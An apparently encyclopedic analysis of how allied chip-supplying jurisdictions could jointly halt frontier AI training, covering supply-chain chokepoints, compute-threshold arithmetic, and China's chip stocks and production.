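# Coordinated Halts on Frontier AI Among the Allied Jurisdictions That Supply Its Chips

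## What a coordinated halt would stop, and which jurisdictions make what

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Most companies that build these models are American. The chips they train on come from a supply chain that runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, with smaller contributions from other European Union members and the United Kingdom. In a coalition halt, several of these jurisdictions would jointly impose a stop on frontier AI development by restraining their own developers, denying inputs to others, or both. No group of governments has imposed one.

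If one government orders its developers to stop, whether the halt holds depends on what other governments do. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from a US research group that favours a halt. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in a November 2026 essay that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (excerpted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A laboratory in an allied country such as Britain or France could also carry on, hire the engineers idled by the American order, and rent computing power wherever the law still allowed it.

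The other governments would therefore have to stop frontier development on their own soil and keep the chips and machinery they sell from reaching anyone outside the halt who continues it. Scher and colleagues think a halt must extend to all countries, not just allies, and their treaty puts the United States and China jointly in the lead. A halt among allies would take less diplomacy, but control of supply would have to make up for China's absence from the agreement.

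### Four things a government can stop

A stop to training runs restrains AI developers and the data centres that serve them. Proposals usually set the limit in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses, which is the usual measure of its size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", treats that total as a key determinant of what a large model can do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2×10^25, ten thousand times as much. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban is strict enough to cover a run like that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4×10^24 FLOP.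 It would apply only to making new models, so people could keep using existing ones.

A halt on release is a weaker measure, because it restricts only what a developer can offer customers. The clearest case so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. As Anthropic described it, the directive covered access but not training. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

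A model that nobody outside the company can use may still push the frontier forward. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributes the faster progress since about the summer of 2026 primarily to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that work can happen entirely in-house. A trained model is also hard to contain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train, but a single cluster of a few processors can then run it. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the top open models come to around one terabyte, and no government could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy, which is a strong reason for a halt to take effect before training.

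Stopping chip sales restrains would-be buyers but doesn't affect chips already delivered, which their owners can keep using to train models for as long as the chips work. Governments can also restrict access to chips at home. Belfield suggests that only developers who submit to oversight should be able to accumulate advanced chips in large numbers.

Halting the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools would restrain foreign chipmakers first, and foreign AI developers only later, as fewer chips get made. The lag could be long. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market in the most important of these tools, estimates in its 2025 annual report that about 95% of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Ending sales would therefore cap a rival's stock of machines without shrinking it, which is why servicing matters separately. US rules already limit the support that American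 citizens and residents may give to advanced chip factories in China, even for non-US equipment. The effect of withdrawing servicing depends on how well the machines' owners can manage without it, and ASML warns investors that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or find other suppliers.

### Stopping at home and withholding abroad

A coalition halt can combine a domestic halt, which stops developers inside member jurisdictions, with supply denial, which withholds chips, chipmaking tools, servicing or computing access from outsiders. A government can do either without the other. The United States has practised supply denial against China for years while its own developers trained ever larger models. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an analysis of the US-led supply-chain coalition of that name, the cut-down H20 was the only Nvidia AI chip that could legally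 go to China until December 2025, when Washington authorised sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. In the hypothetical reverse case, the United States would forbid its developers to start another large training run but let Nvidia keep selling chips abroad.

An export-control order can cut off domestic users too. The directive against Anthropic was aimed at foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

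### Halting and pacing

Pacing slows progress without stopping it. Amodei, who argued for it in September 2026, wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would take longer to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The plan also has AI companies in democratic countries coordinate, including on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, so it involves much the same countries as a coalition halt. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build it first. As its own first step, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, whereas a halt would postpone that run indefinitely.

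Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this falls well short. Lifland argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. Daniel Eth, whom thezvi quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to declining to bolt on a rocket engine.

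In practice, pacing and a halt require much the same capabilities. Barnett points out that a state must be able to monitor training within its borders whether it wants to slow, steer or stop AI. But a leading country can hope to keep its lead under pacing, whereas a halt freezes its progress and lets others catch up. A government's support for pacing therefore does not show that it would join a halt.

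### From lithography machine to data centre

Denying supplies to outsiders works only if the coalition makes things they need. Park (2026) argued in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot substantially slow China by itself, because US allies produce the memory chips and much of the manufacturing equipment. Tracing one product, such as Nvidia's B300 AI processor, from the start of its production helps show which jurisdictions make what.

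**Lithography (Netherlands, Germany, Japan).** A chip starts as a blank disc of silicon, the wafer. A lithography machine projects light through or off a patterned plate, the mask, and prints circuit patterns on the wafer layer by layer. The finest detail it can print follows the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how much light the optics gather and focus, and k₁ covers everything else in the process. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. They are called immersion machines because a film of water sits between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35, as ASML explains. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, with an aperture of 0.33 or, in the newest model, 0.55. For the same k₁, the formula gives EUV features about 3.5 times finer than immersion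 DUV, or nearly six times finer with the newest optics. Chipmakers without EUV can recover some of the difference by exposing the same layer several times, but this adds steps and error. EUV avoids most of this, and IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* describes it as the enabling technique for the 5, 3 and 2 nanometre generations of chips.

The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes EUV machines. In DUV it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan, and Nikon also makes immersion machines. So the Netherlands could cut off the supply of EUV machines by itself, but stopping the supply of immersion machines would require Japan as well.

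ASML could not build its EUV machines without German parts, though Germany makes no such machines itself. Every ASML system since the late 1980s has used optics from Zeiss. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machines use mirrors instead of lenses. ASML says that if a mirror were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. The light comes from droplets of molten tin. One laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one vaporises it, which ASML says happens 50,000 times a second. The German firm TRUMPF supplies the laser (*What EUV lithography is*). Belgium is home to imec, a nanoelectronics research centre that signed a new partnership agreement with ASML in 2025.

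**Materials and other tools (Japan, United States, Austria).** Before each exposure, the wafer needs a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. Three Japanese firms, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, dominate its supply, according to ORF Middle East. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which uses data from around 2021, found that a few American and Japanese companies make most of the machines in a chip factory other than lithography tools.

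| Step | What it does | Main suppliers, per Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Lays thin films of material on the wafer | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron, Kokusai (Japan) |
| Coating and developing | Applies and processes the photoresist | Tokyo Electron, Screen (Japan) |
| Advanced photomasks | Carry the pattern to be printed | Producers in Japan and the US, a few in Taiwan |
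| Etching and cleaning | Cuts the pattern into the layer beneath | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron, Screen, Hitachi (Japan) |
| Wafer bonding | Joins wafers together | EV Group (Austria); SUSS MicroTec (Germany) |

Raw materials are the weak point in the allies' chip supply chain. China does almost 90% of the world's rare-earth refining, according to the Elcano Royal Institute, and it put export controls on gallium and germanium in 2023.

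**Design (United States, United Kingdom, Germany).** Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, all American, are the leading designers of AI chips outside China. They depend on specialised design software, mainly from US firms such as Synopsys, though Germany's Siemens is the chief European supplier. Arm, a Japanese-owned company based in the UK, licenses ready-made blocks of chip design to others. Lin doubts that design is a good place to apply pressure over the long term, because software and intellectual property cross borders more easily than machines.

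**Fabrication (Taiwan).** TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the logic chips for all four American designers. These chips do the calculating in an AI processor. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also buy EUV machines, but neither has taken over this work. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, so even a complete stop at this stage would leave some chips partway through production.

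**Memory (South Korea, United States).** High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Without it, an AI chip runs far below its capacity. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes, more than double the H200's 141. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply HBM to the American designers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The United States has already used export controls to restrict HBM supply. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new controls effectively closed that market.

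**Packaging (Taiwan).** TSMC then joins the processor and memory with a method called CoWoS, which sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging and testing take place largely in China and Southeast Asia, but ordinary packaging cannot make the connections dense enough for an AI chip. Epoch AI found that CoWoS capacity, not the supply of logic chips, limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. Taiwan could therefore stop production of the B300 at two stages, when the processor is made and when it is packaged.

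**Data centres and developers (United States, United Kingdom, France).** The finished chips go into data centres, where the domestic halt applies instead of supply denial. Barnett reports that relatively few large sites hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, which makes them easier to find and monitor. Some are outside the seven jurisdictions. The Elcano Royal Institute notes that Chinese companies have gained access to advanced chips through data centres in Malaysia and Singapore.

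The United States has most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google DeepMind is based in Britain but has an American parent company, so the British and American governments would each have some power over it. The EU's best-known developer is Mistral AI of France. Its lead investor is the Dutch company ASML, which invested €1.3 billion in 2025 for a stake of about 11%. In a full coalition halt, ASML would lose sales and its stake in Mistral would lose value.

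Britain also has a state body that can examine frontier models, the AI Security Institute. It worked with Anthropic, the US government and private testers on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's launch. A coalition that set its limit by capability instead of FLOP would need testers like these in every country where developers work.

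## How large a share of the supply chain a coalition must control

The seven jurisdictions could stop almost every stage in making a B300. Whether this would keep an outsider from training a frontier model depends on how much computing power the outsider could still assemble, which is hard to estimate from market shares.

### When a halt binds

Suppose the members agree that nobody may train a model with more than L FLOP. The halt is binding if outsiders cannot exceed L either, at any point while it lasts. The largest run they could complete is

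largest run = computing power × utilisation × time

Computing power is the combined top speed of the chips they can put to work, in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, since they spend much of their time waiting for data. The halt binds if

largest run < L, on every day of the halt

The cautious assumption is that outsiders pool all their chips in a single training run. This overstates what they could do today, because their chips are spread across many sites and belong to rival companies and governments. But a government can order its companies to share chips, and engineers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one run over separate clusters. Barnett lists distributed training among the ways a compute limit could fail.

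### Why a majority share is the wrong test

A chipmaker needs every step in the chain. Citing the OECD, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) puts production at more than 1,000 process steps, with as many as 500 specialised chemicals for some chips. If one input is missing, output can stop even when everything else is to hand. So the step at which outsiders have the least capacity sets the ceiling on their output:

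new output = the minimum, across all steps, of (capacity at that step ÷ amount each chip needs)

A coalition can restrain outsiders far more by controlling nearly all of one step in the chip supply chain than by controlling most of every step. Suppose the world makes 100 chips a year in ten steps. A coalition that controls 80% of every step leaves outsiders able to make 20 chips a year. One that controls 99% of a single step and none of the other nine leaves them able to make only one, even though its average share across the steps is about 10%.

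Counts of concentrated markets can overstate a coalition's leverage. The Elcano Royal Institute finds more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region controls over 65% of the world market. If a region withheld a 65% share, outsiders would still have 35%, which is enough for a large AI industry. Still, near-total control is more realistic for AI chips than for most technologies. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

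The amount of money spent on a step is a poor test of whether a coalition must control it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, shows that when an input's price rises, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, so doubling its price would hardly matter, but a chipmaker that needed gallium and could get none would have no product to sell. ASML received about a fifth of chip equipment revenue in 2025 ($27.5 billion of $136.2 billion), according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, yet it is the only company that sells EUV machines.

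The minimum rule applies only to steps that outsiders cannot replace. A coalition that includes the Netherlands controls 100% of EUV sales, but outsiders can still make AI chips down to the 7-nanometre generation on immersion DUV machines. These chips are worse and cost more to make, but a developer can compensate by using more of them. Controlling EUV therefore lowers the quality and quantity of outsiders' chips, but controlling immersion DUV would do much more to stop new production.

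Outsiders' capacity to train AI models depends on how many chips they have, not on their share of the world total. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to an expected 2.2% in 2027. If Nvidia's capacity grew more than 2.4-fold over those two years, Chinese output would rise even as that percentage fell, and a coalition tracking only the percentage would miss the increase.

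### The steps, and what one departure would cost

The published shares vary in quality. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives HBM revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Akimitsu's 92% for Taiwan's leading-edge factories goes back to a 2021 study, so it is only a rough guide. The figure for immersion DUV is a June 2026 estimate by the AI Futures Project, reported in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives Chinese suppliers' share of the photoresist used with immersion machines. That share is more useful here than Japan's because it shows what China, the largest outsider, would have left. The figure for coating tools is the least certain and comes from The Machine Behind AI, a website on the AI supply chain.

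| Step | Share | If one member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | Without the Netherlands, the coalition no longer controls sales, though Germany could withhold mirrors and lasers |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML 98.7% | Without the Netherlands, control is gone. Without Japan, little changes at first |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan 92% | Without Taiwan, control is gone. Without South Korea or the US, outsiders gain a smaller source |
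| Advanced packaging | TSMC 90% | Without Taiwan, control is gone |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Without South Korea, about 83% of supply opens up. Without the US, 18% does |
| Immersion photoresist | Chinese suppliers under 1% | Without Japan, the main suppliers are free to sell |
| Coating and developing tools | Tokyo Electron 91% | Without Japan, control is gone |
| Etching tools | Top five firms hold 70% of all wafer-fabrication equipment | Without the US or without Japan, outsiders have a supplier |

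The 70% in the last row understates the coalition's control over chipmaking equipment. It is a share of the whole equipment market, but the leading firms' products are complementary. A factory needs complete production lines and cannot make up for missing etching machines with extra inspection tools. American and Japanese companies both make etching machines, so cutting off the supply would require both governments to restrict sales.

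An American departure from the HBM controls looks minor in the table, since Micron has only 18% of the market. But outsiders start with almost no HBM of their own. Access to Micron could take them from near zero to almost a fifth of world supply, which might be enough for very large training runs. The useful comparison is with what outsiders lack, and on that comparison no supplier of HBM is small. (If the United States left altogether, the halt would in any case fail at home, because most of the leading developers are American.)

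Japan's share of immersion lithography sales understates what it could supply. Nikon sold 11 immersion machines in the year to March 2024 (van Gerven, *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion*, 2025) and none in fiscal 2026 (van Gerven, *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*, 2026), while ASML shipped 131 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. But Nikon knows how to build the machines and plans to deliver a prototype of a new model by 2027, which it is designing to work alongside ASML's. If ASML stopped selling to countries outside the coalition and Japan had not joined, Nikon would be the only established supplier left in that market. A coalition should therefore count what each country could produce during the halt, as well as what it sells now.

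A halt can survive the departure of one member. If South Korea left but Taiwan stayed, outsiders could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but would still have to make and package the processors themselves. If Taiwan left but South Korea and the United States stayed, outsiders could order processors but would have hardly any HBM to put beside them. Because the scarcest input limits output, a coalition that holds two irreplaceable steps in different countries can lose one and keep the halt binding. Controlling all seven or eight steps is mainly insurance against defection. However, if the remaining chokepoint is slow to take effect, as with control over sales of new lithography machines, outsiders may have years of extra output first.

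Shares can also shift during a halt. A US bill, the MATCH Act, would have officials identify "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries cannot produce themselves, and the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) gives immersion DUV machines as an example. That example came into doubt within four months, when The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that a Shanghai company had begun mass production and planned to deliver machines to major Chinese chipmakers that year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had expected commercial scale in the mid-2030s, and James's headline gives 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese machine for 7-nanometre chips. The reports and the forecasts may both be right, because chipmakers must still get the delivered machines to run reliably, and a leading-edge factory takes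 two to four years to qualify a new tool, according to The Machine Behind AI.

The gap in memory looks similar. Downing (2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*) wrote in November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary memory, reportedly plans to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation, although only 20% to 30% of its output works so far (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). But CXMT's share of the ordinary memory market rose from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, so a coalition that relied on controlling HBM for a five-year halt would be taking a risk.

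Coalition members also depend on outside suppliers. VAT Group of Switzerland has 75% of the market for the vacuum valves used in etching and deposition tools, and China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. If either cut off supply, the members' chip production could suffer. A cutoff would hurt less during a halt, since members that had stopped frontier training would need fewer new AI chips.

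### What outsiders would have to work with

New production is only one source of computing power. The total is

outsiders' computing power = surviving stock + new output + leakage

**Surviving stock** is the chips outsiders own when the halt begins, minus those that later fail. Barnett warns that states expecting a halt might stockpile chips, and that some would keep chips in military data centres where nobody could count them. A long public negotiation could therefore make a halt harder to enforce.

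**New output** is what outsiders manufacture after that day. The minimum rule applies to each month's output, and the chips accumulate. An outsider that can make only 1,000 chips a month will have made 60,000 after five years.

**Leakage** covers chips that members make but outsiders still obtain, by smuggling them, buying them through front companies, or renting time on them in someone else's data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect its diversion through third countries, and prevent a restricted company from renting the same computing power through a cloud service. The controls provide none of these abilities, and they don't stop a company from combining many chips that are too weak to be controlled.

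Coalition members can observe new chip production fairly well because it comes from a handful of large factories. Barnett considers it much easier to track than chips already sold, but the sold chips are the ones outsiders could use on the first day of a halt.

### How soon each kind of denial takes effect

Rented computing is the quickest to cut off. A data-centre operator in a member country can close a customer's account within a day, which immediately ends the customer's access, even partway through a training run. A member can order operators on its own soil, and perhaps its own companies abroad, to do this, but a customer outside the coalition can look for an operator beyond the coalition's reach.

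Ending the servicing of chipmaking tools would probably take weeks to months to have an effect, as machines break down and spare parts run out. Chipmakers spend heavily on support, with maintenance and upgrades bringing in €2.5 billion of ASML's €8.8 billion in sales in the first quarter of 2026, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. The Next Web reports that the MATCH Act's ban on servicing would affect every advanced and near-advanced chip factory in China. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, supporters of the ban expect broken machines to stay out of action, while sceptics reply that Chinese engineers could in time service them with domestic parts, and that ASML and Tokyo Electron already have offices across China. Both could be right at different times, with factories losing output at first and recovering part of it as local engineers learned.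 In that case, ending servicing would be more useful for a short halt than for a long one.

Photoresist and other chemicals fall in the same range. A factory uses up resist with every wafer, so if its supply is cut off, it can run only as long as its stocks last, unless it finds a substitute.

Denying outsiders finished chips takes months to have an effect. Once shipments in transit have arrived, outsiders can add to their total only through their own production and leakage. Denying them HBM takes longer, because buyers can stockpile stacks and attach them to processors later. Chinese customers stockpiled HBM on a large scale before the US controls of December 2024.

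Cutting off sales of chipmaking tools reduces outsiders' output only two, five or ten years later, because their factories keep the machines they have and new machines need installation and qualification before they produce anything. Denying tools therefore adds almost nothing to a one-year halt, but it may decide the outcome of a ten-year halt, because by then outsiders' output depends on how many factories they have managed to equip. A coalition that expects a long halt needs to stop tool sales well before they appear to matter.

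### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Take 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. They run at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 17 times GPT-4's total. Now take the strict limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, and ask how many of the same chips could reach it in the same time:

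10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 290 chips

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the 290 needed for a training run of 10^24 FLOP would have cost around $9 million. An outsider willing to let the run take a year would need only 80. If outsiders owned 100,000 chips when the halt began, then even if the members recovered 99% of them, the remaining 1,000 would be more than three times the 290 needed.

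The same arithmetic gives the share of supply a coalition must control:

required share = 1 − (chips the limit allows − surviving stock − leakage) ÷ (world output before the halt × length of halt)

"Chips the limit allows" is the number of chips that would just reach L in one 100-day run. The required share applies to the step the coalition uses as its chokepoint, and the calculation assumes outsiders have enough of everything else. Suppose outsiders begin with 10,000 chips and obtain another 5,000 through leakage, and that the world made 10 million such chips a year before the halt. All three figures are invented, and the starting stock is deliberately small.

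| Limit, in FLOP | Chips the limit allows | Share needed for a 2-year halt | Share needed for a 5-year halt | 2-year halt, limit cut threefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | Cannot bind | Cannot bind | Cannot bind |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | Cannot bind | Cannot bind | Cannot bind |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 99.93% | 99.97% | Cannot bind |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 98.6% | 99.5% | 99.91% |
| 10^28 | 2.9 million | 85.6% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

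"Cannot bind" means that outsiders already have enough chips, so the halt would fail even if the coalition controlled all future supply. The required share depends most on the limit. Raising the limit from 10^26 to 10^28 increases the share that outsiders may keep from less than a thousandth to about a seventh. A longer halt requires the coalition to control a higher share because small amounts of new output add up over time.

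The starting stock matters at least as much as the market share. If outsiders began with a million chips instead of 10,000, no degree of control would hold them to a limit of 10^27, and holding them to 10^28 over two years would require control of about 91% of the market. A halt's start date is therefore very important, because each year of ordinary chip sales moves a limit or two from the lower part of the table to the upper.

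The last column allows for gains in algorithmic efficiency. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Outsiders could therefore stay under a fixed FLOP limit while training increasingly capable models. To hold capability constant, members would have to lower the limit as fast as efficiency improved. At the slow end of the range, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 after two years and 400 after five. At the fast end, it would need about 28 after two years.

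The conclusion depends on where in that range the gains fall. If they were threefold, a coalition might have several years before outsiders could reach its limit with their existing chips, but if they were sixtyfold it would have months. Historical rates may also be a poor guide, since a domestic halt would idle many of the researchers who produce the gains, while AI systems that can do research might speed up gains outside the coalition. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. A coalition can impose those on its own researchers, but it cannot impose them on outsiders by withholding chips.

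### What control of future supply can enforce

The coalition's strongest power is over the growth of outsiders' computing power. If it controls nearly all of one irreplaceable step in the supply chain, it can keep outsiders close to their present level, and it can do so for years if it also withholds chipmaking tools. It can therefore enforce a limit on training runs set well above what outsiders can reach now. Such a limit would be a halt in the ordinary sense, because it would stop anyone from going far beyond today's largest runs, but outsiders could still catch up to it.

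*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that governments could stop all production of new AI chips if necessary, because the world has so few advanced factories, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers. But it also finds that controlling factories becomes less effective as the limit on training runs comes down. A factory able to make frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to hide, but a lower limit also covers runs that can use simpler chips, which more factories can make. Tracking each new chip and refusing transfers would still work, and tracking chipmaking machines as well would partly make up for the weaker control of factories.

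Denying supply does not affect the chips outsiders already own. To enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach that total, so the threshold suits the limit, but enforcing it requires inspectors to find and watch chips wherever they are. Coalition members can accept such inspections, but an outsider that has refused the halt has no reason to let inspectors in. An allied coalition could use supply denial alone to hold the rest of the world to a high limit, but a limit near 10^24 FLOP would restrain only its own members.

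## What countries outside the coalition could still train

Outside the coalition, only China trains models near the frontier. Dror Poleg added up training compute by country from a database of notable models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Whether a halt constrains frontier training outside the coalition therefore depends mostly on how many AI chips China has, can make without allied parts, and can rent.

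Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure a chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Two chips that are each half as fast as an H100 count as one H100e.

### What China can make by itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Because each chip is less powerful than an Nvidia H100, these amount to only 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI bases its estimate on the memory available for each kind of chip, and much of that memory is foreign.

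| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and full supply denial would also end the smuggling. That leaves 990,000 chips a year, or roughly 500,000 H100e. This figure overstates training capacity, because Huawei designed the 950PR for one stage of running finished models, and its memory has half the bandwidth of the older 910C's.

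High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer than the processors that use it. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that making millions of Huawei's Ascend processor dies a month would take at most 20,000 of them. But SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does, and takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with three at TSMC for similar processes, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. Huawei has shrunk the dies in its newest chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain defects.

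The memory shortage should ease. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make about a million H100e in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Under very optimistic assumptions about memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. These forecasts assume today's controls. A coalition that also cut off tools and servicing would make such growth much harder, unless Chinese toolmakers could provide replacements.

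Epoch AI judges that China's own EUV machines will probably not arrive until after 2030. Until then, SMIC cannot get beyond roughly the 5-nanometre generation, and its best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei plans in the long term to stack one layer of logic on another, which raises density without finer printing. The first stacked Ascend chip is due in 2030. Export controls do not cover the machines that bond the layers, so Chinese companies can buy them from EV Group of Austria and Besi of the Netherlands. An allied coalition could block those sales, though the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026.

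### The chips China already has

By the end of 2025, China had probably acquired about 1.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) through legal purchases and domestic production. This estimate is based on Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which describes 300,000 H100e as roughly a quarter of that total. The legal purchases include about $18 billion of Nvidia's cut-down H20 chips, which provided only about 220,000 H100e.

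Epoch AI estimates that smuggling added 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. One started with the nearly 300,000 H100e that indictments and press investigations alleged had gone missing, and scaled that figure up to account for undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each seemed to handle. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are close, but this is only partly reassuring because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, and the detection rate (anywhere from 10% to 80%) is close to a guess. An analyst at ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, which is within Epoch AI's range.

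Adding Huawei's 2026 output brings China's stock to about 2.7 million H100e. This excludes smuggled chips and legal imports from 2026, as well as the output of other Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Legal imports may have added little, since Tom's Hardware reported Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero". Customs data suggest a larger stock. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the AI computing power sold since 2022 at about 10%, which would be more than 4 million H100e if the world total has passed 40 million. Three million is a reasonable working figure for the end of 2026, but the evidence fits anything from 2 to 5 million.

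US licensing decisions could change China's stock of computing power faster than Chinese factories could. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 matches an H100 in arithmetic speed, so those sales alone would double China's stock.

China's chips are also scattered. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips and should reach 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which draws on satellite images and company disclosures. The largest American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, holds the equivalent of 1.475 million, about 18 times as many. China may have bigger sites that nobody outside the country has identified. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that its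 site-by-site survey covered only 44% of the world's AI computing power.

### Computing rented abroad

Chinese developers also train on chips in other countries. Alibaba and ByteDance have sent training jobs for their latest models to data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot. Tom's Hardware explained that this was legal if a non-Chinese company owned and ran the hardware. Park notes that US guidance in May 2026 clarified the licensing rules for advanced chips shipped to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, but a company that only rents chips has none shipped to it.

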